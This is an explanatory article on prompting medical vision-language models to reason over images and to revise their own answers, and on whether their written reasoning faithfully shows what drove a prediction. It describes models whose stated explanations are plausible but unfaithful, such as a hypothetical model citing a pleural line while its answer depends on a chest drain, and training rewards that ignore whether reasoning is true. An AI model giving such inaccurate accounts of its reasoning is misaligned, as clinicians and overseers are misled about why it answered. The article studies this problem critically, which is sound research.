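# Multimodal and self-reflection prompting of language models, and whether their stated reasoning shows what drove a prediction

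## What are multimodal reasoning, self-reflection prompting and a faithful explanation?

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and generates text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. A vision-language model also takes images as input. Given a chest X-ray and a question about it, it can answer in one word or write several paragraphs of reasoning about the lungs, heart and bones before reaching a conclusion. Multimodal reasoning is written reasoning that draws on more than one type of input, such as an X-ray together with a patient's history and blood results.

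Clinicians have good reason to want an explanation of a model's answer. A doctor who knows which sign led a model to predict a collapsed lung can check the X-ray for it. The model's written reasoning looks like such an explanation, but it only helps in this way if the stated reasons produced the answer, and readers can't assume they did.

### From an image to a written answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers. An image has to enter the model in the same form. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common design in which an image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder then adjusts each list based on the others, so that it includes some information about the patch's surroundings. Another component converts the results into tokens that the language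 model can process alongside text.

MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, follows the architecture of Google's general-purpose Gemma 3, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 3 divides each 896-by-896-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which form a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). It then averages neighbouring patches to reduce the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens per image. Commercial developers are often less open. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4's image encoder.

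The language model then writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, and adds that token to the input for the next step. Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, a paper on generating chest X-ray reports, express this as a product:

P(r | v, u) = ∏ₜ P(rₜ | v, u, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

Here v stands for the visual tokens, u for the prompt, and rₜ for the token at position t of the report r. The probability of each new token depends on the image, the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

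Stated reasoning, which a model writes before or with its answer, is both an output and an input to the next step. Once the model has written "the heart is enlarged", those words can influence everything that follows. Srivastava and colleagues measured attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, on 100 X-rays. As the report grew, attention to the image fell and attention to the text rose. They suspect that the model then starts to use its own words in place of visual evidence. An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur together in training reports, so writing the first may make the model more likely to write the second, even when the X-ray shows no fluid. The suggested explanation remains a hypothesis, and attention weights are an imperfect guide to what influences an output.

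The image and the question also stay in the input until the model writes its last word, and the formula doesn't require the answer to depend on the written reasons. A model could write three sentences about the edge of the lung and still base its answer on something else in the picture.

### Prompting for reasoning and for review

Direct answering means prompting a model for the answer alone. If the prompt asks for step-by-step working instead, the reply contains stated reasoning, called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. When asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

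In self-reflection prompting, a user or program gives the model's reasoning and answer back to it, with an instruction to review them and correct any errors it finds. For an X-ray, the instruction might be to check each cited finding against the image. Unless the prompt includes new information, the model reviews its work with the same evidence it had the first time. The review is also generated text, so, like the first explanation, it may not report what drove the answer.

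Reasoning-trained models write long reasoning without any such instruction because developers have trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical example. Radiologists dictated their thoughts while reading 100 chest X-rays. Another language model rewrote about 100,000 hospital reports in the same style, and the team trained its model to imitate the rewritten reports.

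In the reinforcement learning stage, the model then made 16 attempts at each film. The score depended mainly on the overlap between the abnormalities in its answer and those on record. An attempt in the wrong format got no credit for overlap, and replies shorter than 400 tokens incurred a penalty. No part of the score depended on whether the reasoning was true or whether the answer came from it. Myronenko and colleagues added the length penalty because the model otherwise learned to cut its reasoning short once the list of abnormalities was correct. That suggests the model did not need much of the text to produce the list.

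Users of commercial products may never see the full reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text from its Claude models is always a summary of the raw chain of thought, and that many of the models return no thinking text by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a similar policy for o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning users see only in summarized form. A clinician using such a product reads a summary of the stated reasoning, and the summary may have faults of its own.

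Researchers use standard question sets to test whether these methods improve answers. MedQA contains text-only multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. VQA-RAD pairs 315 radiology images with questions that clinicians wrote about them. SLAKE contains 642 medical images and about 14,000 questions in English and Chinese. All three include correct answers, so accuracy is easy to compute, but finding out what a model's answer depended on takes a different kind of test.

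### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. It is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

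They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Someone who already understood how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation, so a reader's rating can only measure plausibility. This applies to the chest X-ray model above. Myronenko and colleagues asked two radiologists to read ten cases with and without its help. The radiologists rated the reasoning about 4.5 out of 5 for correct statements about key observations. With the reasoning and a draft report to edit, they finished reports on abnormal films in about 2.5 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes without help. These results are encouraging about usefulness, though the study was very small, but they cannot support Myronenko and colleagues' further claim that the reasoning reveals why the model reached its conclusion.

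An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights certain words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

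In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) score what a response contains, such as whether the evidence supports each inference. They state that a score is not direct evidence of the model's internal process, and that testing that process requires changing the clinical evidence or the reasoning and observing how the output changes.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted measures of how much users can rely on an explanation method for a particular model, task or kind of input.

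### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 medical papers relied on stated reasoning as an account of the model's computation. They break faithfulness down into four conditions. In their view, an explanation can be a simplified causal model rather than a record of every internal calculation, as long as it identifies the important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer.

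*Causal relevance* applies to individual reasoning steps. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the model's answer.

*Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to depend on the stated reasoning. Suppose the prompt for the triangle problem also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If a model works out the third side correctly but copies the 32 from the prompt without saying so, its answer does not depend on the steps it wrote.

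*Completeness* requires an explanation to include every factor that was critical to the answer. In the triangle case, the explanation leaves out the false line, which was critical.

*Soundness* requires the reasoning to be correct by the standards of its field, whether that is logic, law or medicine.

Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent about the last of these, soundness. They write that it is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they also call all four conditions jointly necessary. The first statement fits the meaning of faithfulness better, since a correct report of bad reasoning will describe bad reasoning. For example, a model might mistake a fold of skin on an X-ray for the edge of a collapsed lung, diagnose a collapsed lung, and cite the edge it detected. Its explanation is faithful even though the diagnosis is wrong. The explanation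 is also useful, because a radiologist can look at the place it describes and recognise the skin fold. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly held that researchers should be able to explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones, and warned against testing faithfulness by comparison with correct answers.

### A worked example: the chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the edge of the lung may appear as a thin pleural line. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is visible on later X-rays, where it shows that doctors have already diagnosed and treated the patient.

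*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that produced scores and no text. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for pneumothoraces with and without a drain. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random film with the condition higher than a random film without it, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had been treated with a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on treated patients, although the untreated patients are the ones whose lives are at risk.

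This gap alone does not prove that the classifier used the drain, since untreated cases might also be harder to see. The size of the gap also varies between models. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that match images with text, and five performed better on films with drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on top of one of those six and found only a small gap, 0.840 versus 0.812, as well as errors in the drain labels.

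Suppose a vision-language model relies only on this shortcut. It answers "yes" whenever a film shows a drain and "no" otherwise, and it adds a sentence about a visible pleural line to every "yes". The test set has 100 films with a pneumothorax, 80 of which show a drain, and 100 films without a pneumothorax, 5 of which show a drain. The model gets 80 of the first group and 95 of the second right, for an accuracy of 87.5%, but it misses all 20 patients with an untreated pneumothorax.

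The explanation doesn't reveal the problem either. Many of the 80 treated patients may have a pleural line on their films, so a radiologist who checks will find it. The explanation is then true of the film and gives a good medical reason for the diagnosis, but it is false as an account of how the model reached its answer. Erasing the drain from the image would change the answer, while erasing the line would not. In terms of the four conditions, the explanation is sound, but the step it cites is irrelevant, the answer does not depend on that step, and the factor that mattered is missing.

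Mentioning the drain in the text would not be enough to fix this. Myronenko and colleagues had radiologists dictate their reasoning under guidelines that listed medical devices before the lungs. A model trained on that style may mention a chest drain first and cite a pleural line later, and the reader would still not know that the drain had determined the answer.

Real explanations leave the same uncertainty. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five open models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, at 69.8%, but detected only 38% of the pneumothoraces. On one film that it got right, it cited a "visible pleural line". It also reported a drain in 54% of a sample of 150 pneumothorax films, and its text does not show which of the two signs its answers depended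 on. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, reported drains in 53% of the same sample but answered "no" on all 432 pneumothorax films in the test, so a drain was evidently not enough to make it answer "yes". Its explanations were no less fluent. On the film that MedGemma got right, it correctly described what a pneumothorax would look like but said there was none.

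## How is a model prompted to reason over images and text, and does it answer better?

A prompt for written reasoning can differ from a prompt for direct answering by a single instruction. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on medical images in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*. For direct answering, they told the model "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." For written reasoning, they wrote "Please reason step by step" and asked for the final answer in a marked box. Other prompts specify the steps to follow.

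### Prompts that set out the steps

Some of these prompts imitate the way doctors learn to diagnose. In *Diagnostic Reasoning Prompts Reveal the Potential for Large Language Model Interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2023) took 518 text-only diagnostic questions from US medical licensing exams and removed the answer options. One prompt began "Use step by step deduction to create a differential diagnosis", a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, and the model then had to work out which one was correct. Two worked examples followed. In the first, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless after hip surgery. The example lists possible causes, including a blood clot in the lung, a fat embolism and a heart attack, and then cites tiny spots of bleeding in the skin as the sign that favours a fat embolism.

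GPT-3.5 answered 46% of the questions correctly with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and 38% with the differential diagnosis prompt. GPT-4 scored 76% and 78% on the same two prompts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Savage and colleagues did not test direct answering, so their results can't show whether written reasoning helped either model.

They concluded that such rationales would give clinicians a way to evaluate how a model arrived at its answer, but one of their own examples gives reason for caution. In that example, a different prompt asked GPT-4 to update the probability of a diagnosis as it went through the evidence. The patient had histoplasmosis, a fungal lung infection, and GPT-4 raised the probability from 25% to 30% on the grounds that her asthma inhaler had not helped. The question mentions the inhaler but doesn't say whether it helped. GPT-4 still reached the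 right diagnosis.

A common way to prompt a model with images is to ask it for a description before the answer. Zhang and colleagues introduced a two-stage method called Multimodal Chain-of-Thought in 2023. According to *Multimodal Analysis of Child-Horse Therapeutic Interactions Using Vision-Language Models* (Dema, Coffin and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a rationale that describes what is visible, then uses it to make its prediction.

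Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested a two-step prompt on 177 microscope images from a quality-control program for laboratories. The first step was "Describe in detail the morphological features you observe in this image", and the second was "Based on your description, what is your diagnosis?" Compared with simply asking for a diagnosis, this raised the best models' accuracy on blood smears by 8–12%, but it made little difference on urine samples or parasites. Blood smears also had the most room for improvement. With the simple question, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 64.1% of them right, compared with 92.0% of the urine images. Gemini's overall accuracy was lower when the prompt listed 20 options to choose from (67.2%) than with the simple question (78.5%). The models date from late 2024, and the team ran each prompt only once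 per image.

A program can also repeat a describe-then-decide prompt and take a vote. Dema and colleagues did this with a model that judged whether a child's posture looked confident in photographs from a horse-therapy program. The model first described the head, shoulders, spine and stance without giving a label, then chose one. All five runs agreed on 70.5% of the images. The photographs had no correct labels to compare against, so this figure measures the stability of the judgments but not their accuracy.

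*MedVCTP*, a 2025 method that requires no additional training, checks the reasoning against the image in a pipeline called See, Think, Confirm:

- In the See stage, image encoders extract visual concepts from the whole image and from regions of it.
- In the Think stage, a language model reasons from those concepts to an answer.
- In the Confirm stage, the pipeline uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to check the rationale, and refines it over several rounds. An instruction for this stage might read, "Your sentence about the left kidney does not fit the image. Revise your reasoning and answer."

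The pipeline reached 85.8% on SLAKE, a 19.4% improvement over versions without the CLIP check. This suggests that the check helps, but it doesn't show that the pipeline beats direct answering. A rationale can also match an image without having influenced the answer, as with the pleural line in the chest drain example.

Another design points the model to a region of interest. Wu and colleagues included in the question the coordinates of a bounding box, a rectangle around the relevant area. Such a prompt might read, "Region of interest: (120, 85) to (210, 160). What does this region show?" The model still receives the whole image, with the coordinates given as text.

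Clinicians rarely diagnose from an image alone, so some systems combine images with other data. *Evidence-Guided Diagnostic Reasoning for Pediatric Chest Radiology* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. The first lists the abnormal findings on a child's chest X-ray. The second makes the diagnosis from the X-ray, that list, the child's demographic details and relevant passages from medical references. The system reached 90.1% accuracy on a public set of children's X-rays, up to 13.1% better than earlier methods, though the gain could come from any of the added parts.

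*M2G-LLM* (2026) combines imaging with clinical notes, laboratory results and diagnosis codes to predict risks such as readmission to hospital within 30 days. A simple prompt with the same kinds of data might read, "Creatinine 2.1 mg/dL (high). Note: two days of worsening breathlessness. Chest X-ray attached. How likely is readmission within 30 days?" The full system had an F1 score of 64.55, a measure that combines the share of predicted cases that were real with the share of real cases the system found. Without the laboratory values the score dropped to 58.34, so those values carried useful information. This is evidence that giving the model more data helps, but it doesn't show whether asking it to reason in writing does.

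### How an early misperception spreads

Wu and colleagues divide written reasoning about an image into three stages. The model first converts the image into visual tokens (image embedding), then describes the image in words, and then reasons from that description to an answer. When answering directly, the model goes straight from the visual tokens to an answer.

The earlier formula for generating text then splits into two products. Here v and u are again the visual tokens and the prompt, and c₁ to c_L are the tokens of the stated reasoning, of which the first k describe the image:

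P(c₁ … c_L | v, u) = ∏ᵢ₌₁ᵏ P(cᵢ | v, u, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) × ∏ⱼ₌ₖ₊₁ᴸ P(cⱼ | v, u, c₁ … cⱼ₋₁)

The first product is the description and the second is the reasoning. Every token of the reasoning depends on the whole description, including any mistakes in it.

Suppose a model again mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, and writes "a thin pleural line is visible at the left apex". The sentence states this without doubt, even though the visual tokens may have been ambiguous. The model might then write that air has collected outside the line and that the patient therefore has a pneumothorax. Each statement follows from the one before, and none corrects the first. A model that answers directly doesn't have to state that there is a line, so it may be able to use weak evidence from the rest of the film. The model that writes out its reasoning still has the image and could in principle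 correct itself, but Wu and colleagues think this becomes less likely as the text grows, because of the kind of shift in attention that Srivastava and colleagues measured.

The accuracy of written reasoning can depend heavily on how well the model describes the image. Suppose a model describes 70% of images correctly, and answers correctly 90% of the time after a correct description and 30% of the time after a wrong one. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. If it scores 75% on the same images when answering directly, written reasoning lowers its accuracy, even though it reasons well from what it has written. If it described 90% of images correctly, its accuracy with written reasoning would be 84%.

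Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, observed errors of this kind in everyday photographs. They showed models original photographs and copies with one object edited out, and asked whether the object was there. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, from 84.1% to 79.7%. Most of the answers that reasoning turned from right to wrong were about removed objects. The model's reasoning described the missing object as present and justified this from the rest of the scene. In one case it inferred a horse from a mounted police officer. But a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, scored slightly higher with reasoning.

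### Seven models on five medical benchmarks

Wu and colleagues tested seven models on five benchmarks of questions about medical images: VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA. Two are open general-purpose models, two are medical models and three are commercial models. The table gives each model's average accuracy across the five benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Type | Direct answering | Step by step | Change |
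|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general, open | 62.43 | 59.10 | −3.33 |
| InternVL3-8B | general, open | 63.17 | 58.19 | −4.98 |
| Lingshu-7B | medical | 70.41 | 61.87 | −8.54 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | medical | 76.42 | 62.09 | −14.33 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | commercial | 72.13 | 67.04 | −5.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | commercial | 50.47 | 46.22 | −4.25 |
| Grok-4-Fast | commercial | 58.41 | 57.02 | −1.39 |

Written reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was InternVL3 on PathVQA, which gained less than a tenth of a point. But the same step-by-step prompt improved Qwen3-VL's results on five general benchmarks, which include science diagrams and mathematics with figures. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) also found that written reasoning works better for mathematical tasks than for perceptual ones.

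The direction of the result is hard to dismiss, but there are reasons to doubt the size of some drops. Hulu-Med's score on SLAKE fell from 87.37% to 63.24%. *Sage-Med* (2026), a technical report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, suggests that Hulu-Med's pattern of strengths reflects training on radiology questions. If that training mostly used short answers, a prompt for long reasoning moves the model away from the format it was trained on most. The two prompts also differ in more than reasoning, since only one limits the answer to a word or phrase. Longer answers to open questions may be harder to match with the reference. Wu and colleagues also do not report whether Gemini-3-Flash did any internal reasoning before its one-word answers.

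To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues blurred the OmniMedVQA images by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell sharply with written reasoning and more gradually with direct answering. They saw the same pattern when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. This fits the idea that written reasoning depends more on the image than direct answering does. It also makes direct answering look less impressive, because a model that still scores well with a black image must be getting its answers from the question. Wu and colleagues call this pseudo-robustness. Alternatively, a model that has to describe a black image may write that there is nothing to see and decline to answer, which a scoring program would count as wrong.

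Reasoning can also hurt performance when there are no images, so poor perception can't explain every case. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) examined 200 text-only medical questions on which step-by-step prompting did worse than direct answering. One question was which drug treats acute gout. When answering directly, the model correctly chose colchicine. In its written reasoning, it also identified colchicine as the acute treatment, but was then sidetracked by irrelevant side effects.

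### Help from boxes and descriptions

If perception is the main problem, giving models the visual information should help written reasoning more than direct answering. Wu and colleagues tested this on SLAKE, the only one of their benchmarks that includes region boxes. They gave four models the box, a description of the image, or both. They call the descriptions "expert-level", but another model wrote them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

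| Model | Prompt | No help | Description | Box and description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | direct | 71.91 | 82.00 | 84.35 |
| | step by step | 66.16 | 81.24 | 84.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | direct | 73.99 | 82.00 | 85.11 |
| | step by step | 68.71 | 80.02 | 85.29 |
| Lingshu-7B | direct | 82.00 | 82.37 | 85.57 |
| | step by step | 75.77 | 78.51 | 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | direct | 87.37 | 87.56 | 88.50 |
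| | step by step | 63.24 | 71.82 | 77.85 |

The box alone also improved accuracy. InternVL3 gained 7.0 points with written reasoning and 4.3 points with direct answering. Lingshu gained 7.0 and 2.1 points, respectively. Hulu-Med gained 9.1 points with written reasoning and nothing with direct answering.

Written reasoning did benefit more than one-word replies, as Wu and colleagues predicted. They also conclude that describing the image and marking the right region together put written reasoning ahead for three of the models, but the margins are only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is better read as a tie.

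A more serious problem is that the description may contain part of the answer. If the question is which organ is enlarged and the description mentions an enlarged heart, the model only has to read the description. When answering directly, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 differed by two points without help but both scored 82.00% with descriptions alone, as one would expect if many answers came from the same text. A box can also reveal part of the answer, because it shows that there is something to find and where it is. Wu and colleagues found that incorrect boxes and descriptions severely reduced accuracy with written reasoning. They see this as confirmation that reasoning depends on correct perception, but a model that copied from the description would fail in the same way. Testing the models on the descriptions without the images would help separate the two explanations.

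SLAKE's boxes come with the dataset, but for a new patient a radiologist or a model would have to draw them. Ding and colleagues had models draw their own boxes on everyday images and put the coordinates in the next prompt. On counting questions about altered pictures, such as a pig with an extra leg, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 8.1% to 29.8%. On the photographs with a removed object, however, the model sometimes drew a box where the object used to be. Its accuracy on those questions was 46.7% when it answered directly and 0% with its own box in the prompt. The model therefore relies on a box much as it relies on a written description, and mistakes in either carry over into its answer.

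Wu and colleagues suggest that hospitals could take such guidance from existing reports and notes, and experiments with real clinical text give this some support. *MedReaMM* (2026) tested models on diagnostic cases that combine medical records, images and captions, and removing any of the three lowered accuracy. When the captions came from other patients' cases, the models did worse than with no captions at all, evidently because they still relied on the text.

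Models can also rely on text at the expense of the image. *ModaLens* (2026) asked models about findings on chest X-rays, giving them the image, the written report, or both. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on patients with the finding and on patients without it, so chance is 0.5. Adding the image to the report lowered balanced accuracy from 0.911 to 0.833 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and from 0.823 to 0.623 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). A report often states whether a finding is present, so a model may score well from the text while doing very little diagnosis.

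The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which a radiology software vendor wrote to present its own model, describes one case in which three general-purpose models read a chest X-ray of a patient whose cancer had spread to both lungs. From the image alone, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 all suggested pneumonia or COVID-19. With the clinical history added, Gemini and Claude correctly identified the metastases, while GPT-5.4 still reported pneumonia. The corrected answers don't show whether the history led the two models to interpret the same spots differently, as it would for a radiologist, or was enough to suggest metastases with little help from the X-ray.

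### Models trained to reason

Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested reasoned because they were prompted to. Models trained to reason might do better, and some let users turn reasoning on and off, which allows a cleaner comparison. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two modes in Gemini-2.5-Flash and Seed1.5-VL in *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*. Some of the team work at ByteDance, which developed Seed1.5-VL. The team tested both models on 2,245 questions from VQA-RAD and 2,000 captioned radiology images. For each task, the instructions were the same in both modes, including the required answer format (such as "yes" or "no" for a yes-or-no question), so the format can't account for any difference.

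Thinking raised Gemini's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 72.12% to 72.93% and Seed's from 75.87% to 76.03%. With 1,192 questions, that is about ten more correct answers for Gemini and two for Seed. On open questions, Seed gained 0.1 points and Gemini lost 0.57. The gains were larger when the models wrote image captions, with Gemini's score rising from 34.68 to 37.12 and Seed's from 36.50 to 37.78. A language model graded the captions, and its scores agreed with those of human professionals 70% of the time.

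Along with these small gains, thinking made answers slower and less consistent. Seed took 10.5 seconds to answer an open question with thinking on and 0.8 seconds with it off. When Hong and colleagues asked each yes-or-no question three times, Gemini gave the same answer every time on 87.1% of the questions without thinking and on 78.3% with it. A clinician who asks such a model the same question twice would therefore be more likely to get different answers, with different reasons for each.

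In results from late 2026, reasoning models also had a larger lead on text than on images. *Sage-Med* compares eight general-purpose reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2-Sol, with 21 general-purpose models that answered directly. The reasoning models scored 9.6 points higher on medical reasoning benchmarks and 7.7 points higher on understanding medical text. On 22 benchmarks of image perception, they averaged 48.09%, compared with 47.55% for the other models. Most of the reasoning models' lead in locating targets on an image came from GPT-6.2-Sol, which scored 64.25%, while the other seven averaged 7.80%.

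The two groups contain different models, so those averages can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Sage-Med* also includes a better comparison of four pairs of Qwen3-VL models, with each pair sharing a size and underlying network. In all four, the version trained to reason did better on medical reasoning and knowledge-intensive questions but worse on the general and specialized tests of image understanding. The evaluation has no results for GPT-6.2-Sol with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show how much of that model's success on images is due to reasoning.

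On some tasks, reasoning seems to be worth the extra time. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) tested models that return a decision without writing out reasoning. They were 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the generative models they were based on when those models reasoned first, but 11 to 76 times faster.

Reasoning can help even with a purely visual task. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked commercial models which way each of the 61 symbols on an eye chart was facing. Switching from fast mode to thinking mode raised Grok's accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6% and Gemini's from 43.0% to 64.4%. Claude gained only 2.6 points, and GPT fell from 97.0% to 93.3%. A model benefits from working through clear, separate symbols in order, which may be why thinking helped much more here than on X-rays, where the difficulty is often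 seeing a faint sign at all.

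## How is a model prompted to check its own answer, and does it correct its errors?

An early mistake in a model's written reasoning can carry through to its answer, and self-reflection prompting is the most direct attempt to prevent this. It needs no training, so it can be used even with commercial models that users can't modify.

### Answer, critique, revise, stop

Most versions of the method follow the same loop:

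1. Answer: the model receives the question and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. Critique: the model receives the question again, along with its reasoning and answer, and lists any problems it finds.
3. Revise: the model receives the critique as well, and writes new reasoning and a new answer.
4. Stop: the program returns the current answer if the critique found no problem or the loop has reached its maximum number of rounds. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

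In *Self-Refine*, Madaan et al. (2023) used one model for the first three steps, with a separate prompt for each. Across seven tasks, from writing dialogue to solving math problems, they reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over a single attempt. But some of these tasks don't test error correction. A model can make a reply more engaging, for example, without finding anything wrong in it. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to end such a loop, either fixing the number of rounds in advance or stopping once the output no longer improves.

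*Reflexion* (2023) bases the model's critique on outside feedback. After each attempt, the model receives a signal from its environment, such as success or failure. It turns this into a written summary, which becomes part of the prompt for the next attempt. The method improved results by 22 points on a set of decision-making tasks and by 20 points on questions that require several facts. The feedback adds information the model didn't have before, namely that its first attempt failed. The medical equivalent would be a biopsy result, which may arrive only after a doctor has had to decide.

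A third approach checks a diagnosis backwards, from the disease to the symptoms it should cause. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, built Dual-Inf, a system of three modules, each a language model. The first reads a clinical note and lists possible diagnoses, with the findings that support each one. The second receives the diagnoses and recalls the symptoms, examination findings and test results that usually go with them. The third compares both lists with the note. It removes incorrect explanations, adds findings that the first module missed, and flags any diagnosis with fewer than three supporting findings. The first module then reconsiders the flagged diagnoses, for up to five rounds.

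Suppose a note describes sudden breathlessness, sharp pain on one side of the chest and absent breath sounds on that side. A diagnosis of pneumothorax passes the check because all three findings fit it. If only two of them fit pneumonia, the model reconsiders that diagnosis.

With GPT-4, Dual-Inf diagnosed text-only notes from medical exercises with 53.3% accuracy. The best alternative, which generated five lines of reasoning and kept the most consistent diagnoses, reached 47.2%. Zhou and colleagues found that every part of Dual-Inf contributed to its performance. But Dual-Inf can require 15 model calls, from five rounds with three modules, compared with five for the alternative, so the extra computation may explain some of the gain.

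The rule of three findings is also questionable. The physicians who annotated the notes gave an average of 3.1 supporting findings per diagnosis, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so many correct diagnoses probably had fewer than three. The second module draws on the model's own knowledge of symptoms, so an error in that knowledge can affect both the diagnosis and the check. The third module adds evidence after the first has made its diagnosis, which can make an explanation more complete without making it more faithful.

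### When revision pays

Revision can correct wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let a be the share of questions that the model answers correctly at first. The fix rate f is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the break rate b is the share of right answers that it spoils. After revision, a(1 − b) of all answers are still right and (1 − a)f have become right, so:

final accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

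Suppose a model's initial accuracy is a = 0.90, and that revision corrects a fraction f = 0.20 of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction b = 0.05 of its right ones. Final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875. Out of 1,000 answers, revision spoils 45 of the 900 right ones and corrects 20 of the 100 wrong ones. Accuracy drops from 90% to 87.5% even though the fix rate is four times the break rate, because the model starts with many more right answers than wrong ones.

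Subtracting the initial accuracy, a, from the final accuracy gives the change, (1 − a)f − ab. Revision therefore raises accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). If the initial accuracy is 90%, the fix rate must be more than nine times the break rate. With the rates in the example, revision would help only a model that starts below 80%.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case in which revision lowered accuracy. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open reasoning-trained model, initially answered 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly. Revision corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers but spoiled 31 of the right ones, a net loss of four. The model was almost 11 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it needed to be more than 12 times as likely to break even, because it began with more than 12 right answers for each wrong one.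 About half of its initial reasoning texts hit a length limit, so the rates might differ with a higher limit.

The formula gives equal weight to correcting a wrong answer and spoiling a right one. Zhang also gives a version that weights spoiled answers differently. In medicine that weight could be high, for instance if revision changes a correct diagnosis of cancer to one of a harmless condition.

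It is hard to get a model to correct more of its wrong answers without also getting it to spoil more of its right ones. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) treats keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones as separate abilities, and found that prompts that improved one tended to worsen the other. Zhang compared five review instructions on yes-or-no reading questions, using the same initial answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while instructions that pushed harder for a change spoiled more answers than they corrected.

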